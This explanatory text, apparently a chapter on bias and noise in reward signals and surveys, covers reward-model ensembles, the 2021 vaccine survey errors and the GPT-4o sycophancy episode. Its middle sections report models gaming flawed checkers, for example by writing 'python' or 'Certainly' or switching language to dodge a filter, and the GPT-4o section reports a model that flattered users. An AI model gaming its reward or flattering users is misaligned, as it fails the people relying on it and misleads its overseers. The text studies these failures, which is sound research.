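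Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

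Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors than models from different runs. They tended to overrate one another's top choices, while models from other runs rated those choices much lower. Averaging therefore worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-*n* selection of Reddit summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

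In reinforcement learning, the ensembles from different pretraining runs also gave higher quality at the same KL divergence, so averaging had a benefit that the KL penalty didn't. Quality still fell in some runs as the proxy score rose. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more of these declines than a larger reward model trained on that data. The larger reward model probably shared some errors with the models it was used to check.

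All the reward models in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the model instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can lead to outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

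### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

One might hope to catch such cases by lowering the score whenever the reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their average, and this did about as well as the plain average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what disagreement measures. Suppose each of *J* judges has a shared error with variance *a* and an independent error of its own with variance *b*. The variance of the average error is *a* + *b*/*J*, as in the earlier formula for raters, but the expected spread of the scores around their average is

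*b*(*J* − 1)/*J*.

The shared error doesn't appear in this expression. With five judges and *b* = 1, the spread is 0.8 whether *a* is 0 or 1, but the variance of the average error is 0.2 when *a* = 0 and 1.2 when *a* = 1.

The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because the scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by that amount. Measuring the shared error requires an outside reference. Even a better judge is an imperfect reference, because its own noise looks like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this problem. The researcher measures the judges' errors against each reference separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which excludes the references' noise.

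Later experiments also found that averaging has a limited effect on shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained without access to the correct answers, and its reward came from language models' evaluations of its solutions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, just as with one evaluator.

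### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows about a bias can try to remove it from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a larger reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they started. The researchers repeated each setting four times, always with a KL penalty of weight 0.02, which did not prevent the shift.

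This can happen in a simple mathematical model. Suppose an answer's length and confidence are normally distributed under the base policy, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 shifts the mean of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward.

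| Length penalty | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.25 | +1.0 |

Before the length penalty is added, confidence doesn't change, because the reward for length lowers it as much as the reward for confidence raises it. The length penalty removes the downward effect, so confidence rises. Doubling the weight of the KL penalty would halve every number in the table, so it would weaken this new bias without removing it.

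Developers usually check such a correction on a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that three kinds of correction can get the same scores on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in it: one that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature, and one that lowers the true reward. The differences appear only in the answers that a model writes after training on the corrected reward. Evaluators can distinguish the three outcomes by measuring those answers and tracking features besides the corrected one. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with this evidence.

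### Random and systematic errors in a checker

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the judge with a program that checks each answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in such a checker. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, which they could generate without limit and check exactly. The table shows the share of new problems each model answered correctly after training. Before training, the shares were 20.6% and 16.2%.

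| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
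| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

If the checker accepts half of all wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and a correct one earns 1, so training still favors correct answers. With the "python" error, a wrong answer containing the word earns as much as a correct one. The models learned to write code-like text and invent its output. With the "Certainly" error, they added the word and mostly reasoned as before, but they stopped learning once every answer earned the full reward.

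Systematic rejections did little harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The random and systematic errors in this comparison occurred at different rates, and matching the rates at the start wouldn't have kept them equal. With random errors, the checker accepted a constant share of wrong answers, but with near misses, that share rose to almost 100% by about step 50. The starting rate also predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up worse. The "python" error started at a very low rate and did the most damage.

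Early stopping would help with some of these errors more than others. With the "python" error, accuracy falls during training, so an earlier version of the model is better than the final one. With the near-miss and "Certainly" errors, accuracy mostly rises and then levels off too low, so stopping earlier would not raise it.

Making the systematic error less reliable helped. When "python" triggered acceptance only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, because a wrong answer containing the word then earned 0.5 on average, less than honest answers earn once a model gets most problems right. Occasionally using a correct checker also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to undo most of the harm from the near-miss and "Certainly" errors, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent the collapse with "python".

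### How a KL penalty interacts with each kind of error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds a similar contrast, but random errors were not always harmless. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Results for Qwen models on this test may overstate their tolerance for random errors. Entirely random rewards raised the score of a related Qwen model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, possibly because the model had already seen the test problems. Egashira and colleagues avoided this by generating new problems.

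In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of this loss can come from the penalty, because random errors shrink the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. If the errors halve that difference, the KL penalty restrains the model as much as one with twice the weight would under a perfect checker. Halving the weight restores the balance between reward and penalty. But if the error is systematic and the model can exploit it, halving the weight would increase the exploitation.

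It therefore matters which kind of error real checkers make. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, found that a trailing period or a line break caused most of the errors. These errors are systematic, but they are rejections of correct answers, which a model can learn to avoid. AI judges more often accept wrong answers. On one test reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

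Models have learned to exploit such weaknesses without help. In one study in the review, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the text it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search still found text that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

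## Observations from large surveys and released AI systems

In the experiments above, researchers either introduced the error deliberately or could compute the true reward. With a published survey or a released AI system, an observer must identify the kind of error afterwards, using an outside measurement of the true target.

### 250,000 responses and a 17-point error

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses, so statisticians could check the surveys' estimates. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checks three surveys: Delphi–Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook; the Census Bureau's Household Pulse; and Axios–Ipsos, a small online panel.

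The table shows their errors in mid-May. The third column gives the margin of error for a simple random sample of the same size. The last column gives the size of the largest random sample that would typically be as far off as the survey was.

| Survey | Responses per round | 95% margin if random (points) | Actual error (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 0.2 | 17 | 9 |
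| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 0.4 | 14 | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 142 |

The last column is calculated from the variance of a yes-or-no answer, which is at most 0.25. A random sample of *n* people therefore has an expected squared error of at most 0.25/*n*. Setting this equal to the Facebook survey's squared error, 0.17², gives *n* = 8.7. Bradley and colleagues also put that survey's effective sample size below 10. The figure for Axios–Ipsos is rougher, because chance could explain much of a 4.2-point error in a sample of 1,000.

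Mistakes in the CDC's count are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the count was off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's error would still be 14 to 20 points.

### Meng's formula

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for errors like these. Let *R* be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, let *G* be 1 for people who have had a dose and 0 for everyone else, and let *f* be the share of the population that responds. The average of *G* among respondents is the population average of *RG* divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. Since *R* has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)), this equals

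error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between responding and having had a dose, and σ is the standard deviation of *G*. The formula is exact for any sample, random or not, provided that people answer truthfully.

About one in a thousand of America's roughly 255 million adults answered the Facebook survey in a given week. The middle factor is then about 32, σ is about 0.5, and an error of 0.17 implies a ρ of only about 0.011. In a random sample, ρ would be far smaller because it would differ from zero only by chance.

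Very small differences in response rates can produce such a correlation. Suppose that 60% of adults have had a dose, and that 126 of every 100,000 of them respond, compared with 56 of every 100,000 other adults. The survey's estimate of uptake is then 77%, which is 17 points too high. The estimate would still be 77% if ten times as many people in each group responded, because ρ would rise by just enough to offset the fall in the middle factor of Meng's formula. In the three-part split of error, the 17 points are target error.

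The published estimates were already weighted, but weighting couldn't fully solve the problem. If too few young people respond, giving each of them more weight corrects the age balance, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if vaccinated people are more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age.

Meng's example uses a survey of the 2016 presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, even a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share only about as accurately as a random sample of 400. For a fixed correlation and sample size, the error also grows with population size. Consistent with this, the survey's estimates for states with more voters tended to miss the actual result by more, relative to their margins of error.

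Restraint tuned on the sample would have made almost no difference to the vaccination estimate. Suppose an analyst had shrunk the estimate toward a default 20 points away. With 250,000 responses, the variance is about 0.000001, so the best shrinkage factor for the proxy target is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.000001), or more than 0.9999. Pooling the responses with those from the more accurate Axios–Ipsos survey wouldn't have helped either, because the larger survey would have dominated the result and left an error of 16.9 points. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests, but this requires knowing which samples are better.

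### Whether the error matters depends on the question

In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early draft of the critique, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the Facebook survey they helped design overstated vaccine uptake, but argue that it was built to detect trends and local outbreaks. If an estimate is always 17 points too high, the change from one week to the next is still right.

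They also argue that the effective sample size, which the draft put at 20, applies only to estimating the national average, since no sample of 20 people can rank 50 states. In simulations, they found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by uptake as accurately as the survey did on March 27, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The survey's rank correlation with the CDC's figures rose from 0.26 in late March to about 0.8 in early May, as differences in uptake between states grew and made the states easier to rank.

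This is good evidence that the survey contained useful information about differences between states, but the evidence on trends is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani report that within most states, the survey's estimates over time had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the CDC's. But the share of people who have had a first dose can only rise, and two rising series have a high rank correlation even if one rises much too fast. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overstated the rate of increase, so their errors were growing and would not have canceled in comparisons over time.

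The CDC's count gives the size of the error but not its cause. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that people may misreport whether they were vaccinated, while Meng's formula assumes they don't. Some of the 17-point error could therefore come from wrong answers rather than from who responded.

A later paper, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern in India. Between May and September 2021, an international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, while a designed survey with about 2,700 responses had an average error of 14%. Both surveys were biased toward overstating vaccine uptake.

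### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

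OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift larger.

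Before release, offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, gave generally good results, including those for behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

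The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery in training data, they will probably reward it in a test as well. The experts' impressions were closer to an independent measurement, but nobody had quantified them so they could be compared with the other measures.

### Was this a wrong target?

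OpenAI's account suggests that the problem was target error more than sampling noise. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the company could collect a great many ratings. More ratings would have given a more precise measure of what people like when they read an answer, which is not always what helps them. The ratings still had some value, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

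A small change in the weight on such a signal can reverse what the whole reward favors. Suppose the primary signal takes away 1 point per unit of flattery and user ratings add 2. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, each unit of flattery earns

2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1.

This is −0.1 at *w* = 0.3, so training reduces flattery, and +0.2 at *w* = 0.4, so training increases it. If the amount of flattery is normally distributed with variance 1 under the base policy, a KL penalty of weight λ limits the increase to 0.2/λ. Doubling λ halves the increase, but no value of λ makes training reduce flattery, whereas lowering *w* to 0.3 does.

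We don't know whether weaker optimization would have prevented the real episode. OpenAI did not publish results from earlier points in training, from runs with a stronger penalty, or from runs that left out one change at a time. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". In the experiments with planted judge biases, researchers knew the size of the bonus and could compare runs with and without it. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is plausible but unproven that user ratings were responsible.

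The immediate fix was a new system prompt, which changed the model's instructions without weakening the optimization or improving the signal, since it involved no retraining. OpenAI describes it as removing much of the harm. The rollback then undid the whole update, including any real improvements. This amounts to a shrinkage factor of zero with the previous model as the default, and it worked because that model was acceptable.

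In its longer-term plans, OpenAI said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, adjust training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and add pre-release tests for it. It also promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These steps add information that thumbs ratings lack. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and a user may stay satisfied for months with a model that encourages bad decisions. Neither account reports how a model trained with the revised signals behaved.

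Some observers thought OpenAI should be more cautious about using user ratings. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI and quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Removing the ratings would avoid their bias but also discard the information in them. Deciding whether to use the ratings requires estimating how often people approve of answers that harm them, which can't be done from ratings alone.

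### Errors that change from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked released models each question many times to compare two ways in which AI could fail. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures don't serve any goal. They treat consistent errors as bias and inconsistent ones as variance, and call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

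Classical variance comes from retraining on a new sample. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the trained model fixed and vary only the random sampling of its words and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. If two training runs produced models that each gave the same wrong answer every time, but the two answers differed, that difference would be variance in the classical sense, while here each model's error would be pure bias. The measured bias can therefore include sampling noise from training as well as target error, and a low variance doesn't mean that the training data were sufficient.

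The main tests covered the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

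Across these tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had a clearly higher variance share than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer on attempts where it is already unsure. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One would expect the share to rise if length itself caused the inconsistency.

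### Larger models and averaged answers

On the easiest MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell as the models grew, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Results for the Gemma 3 family were similar, while Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions.

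In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. Larger models got closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. The task was very simple and its objective was known and correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when developers train a model on the wrong objective.

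The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If the squared bias were 0.2 and the variance 0.6, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance to about 0.02 and its share of the error from 75% to 9%. Averaging is impractical for many actions in the world, such as deleting a file, because an agent can't undo and repeat them.

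### Does the share of variance say anything about danger?

Critics objected that the variance share gives no information about how large or harmful the errors are. On SWE-bench, for example, if a model's code passes a test with probability *p*, the error on that test is 1 − *p*. This splits into a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*.

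| Chance of passing | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first and last models have the same variance, but the better one looks nine times as incoherent because it has less bias. Over many tests, the variance share also depends on whether failures concentrate on particular tests. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest has a variance share of zero, while one that passes each test half the time has a share of 50%. This arithmetic alone does not explain the finding about longer attempts, since accuracy was similar in both groups.

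The critics also argued that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, not because it has a bad goal. Variation is not always a fault either, since a skilled game player may randomize its moves on purpose and a creative writer should not produce the same story every time. If a very capable model had a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance, a large share of its error would come from variance, but this would be no reason to expect it to be harmless.

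Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's senior authors, replied that the measure describes the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, separately from the overall error rate. He argued that developers already work hard to lower the rate but not to change the mix, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. If variance dominates, a model that departs from its training goal is less likely to pursue the same wrong goal across runs and over time. Consistent scheming against its developers would show up as bias. He also defended extrapolating from measured trends, which he trusts more than thought experiments about superintelligent systems.

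The reply answers the objection about size, since a ratio can be informative without measuring the total. It is less convincing about danger, because a model that behaved well on every test and badly elsewhere would show no bias in the tests, and a single harmful action may be dangerous even if the model would not repeat it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects more narrowly that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, even if one accepts its framing and definition of coherence.

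Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to clarify that the measure concerns only variance's share of the error. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues present the results as one piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like systems pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. They add that systems pursuing badly chosen training goals remain a problem.

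### An error in the answer key

The study measures bias against benchmark answers, which it assumes are correct. Suppose the answer key lists B, but the right answer is C. A model that always answers B has no measured error, while one that always answers C appears to have a large bias. Repeating the question would not expose the mistake. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers had no agreed answers, so they measured only how much the responses varied.

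Hägele and colleagues recognize this limit. They split bias into a model's average departure from its training objective and target error, which is the departure of that objective from what the developer intended. They believe target error was negligible in their tasks, which have definite answers. They worry that it would come to dominate when the objective is badly specified, because variance and the other part of bias should both approach zero as models become more capable.
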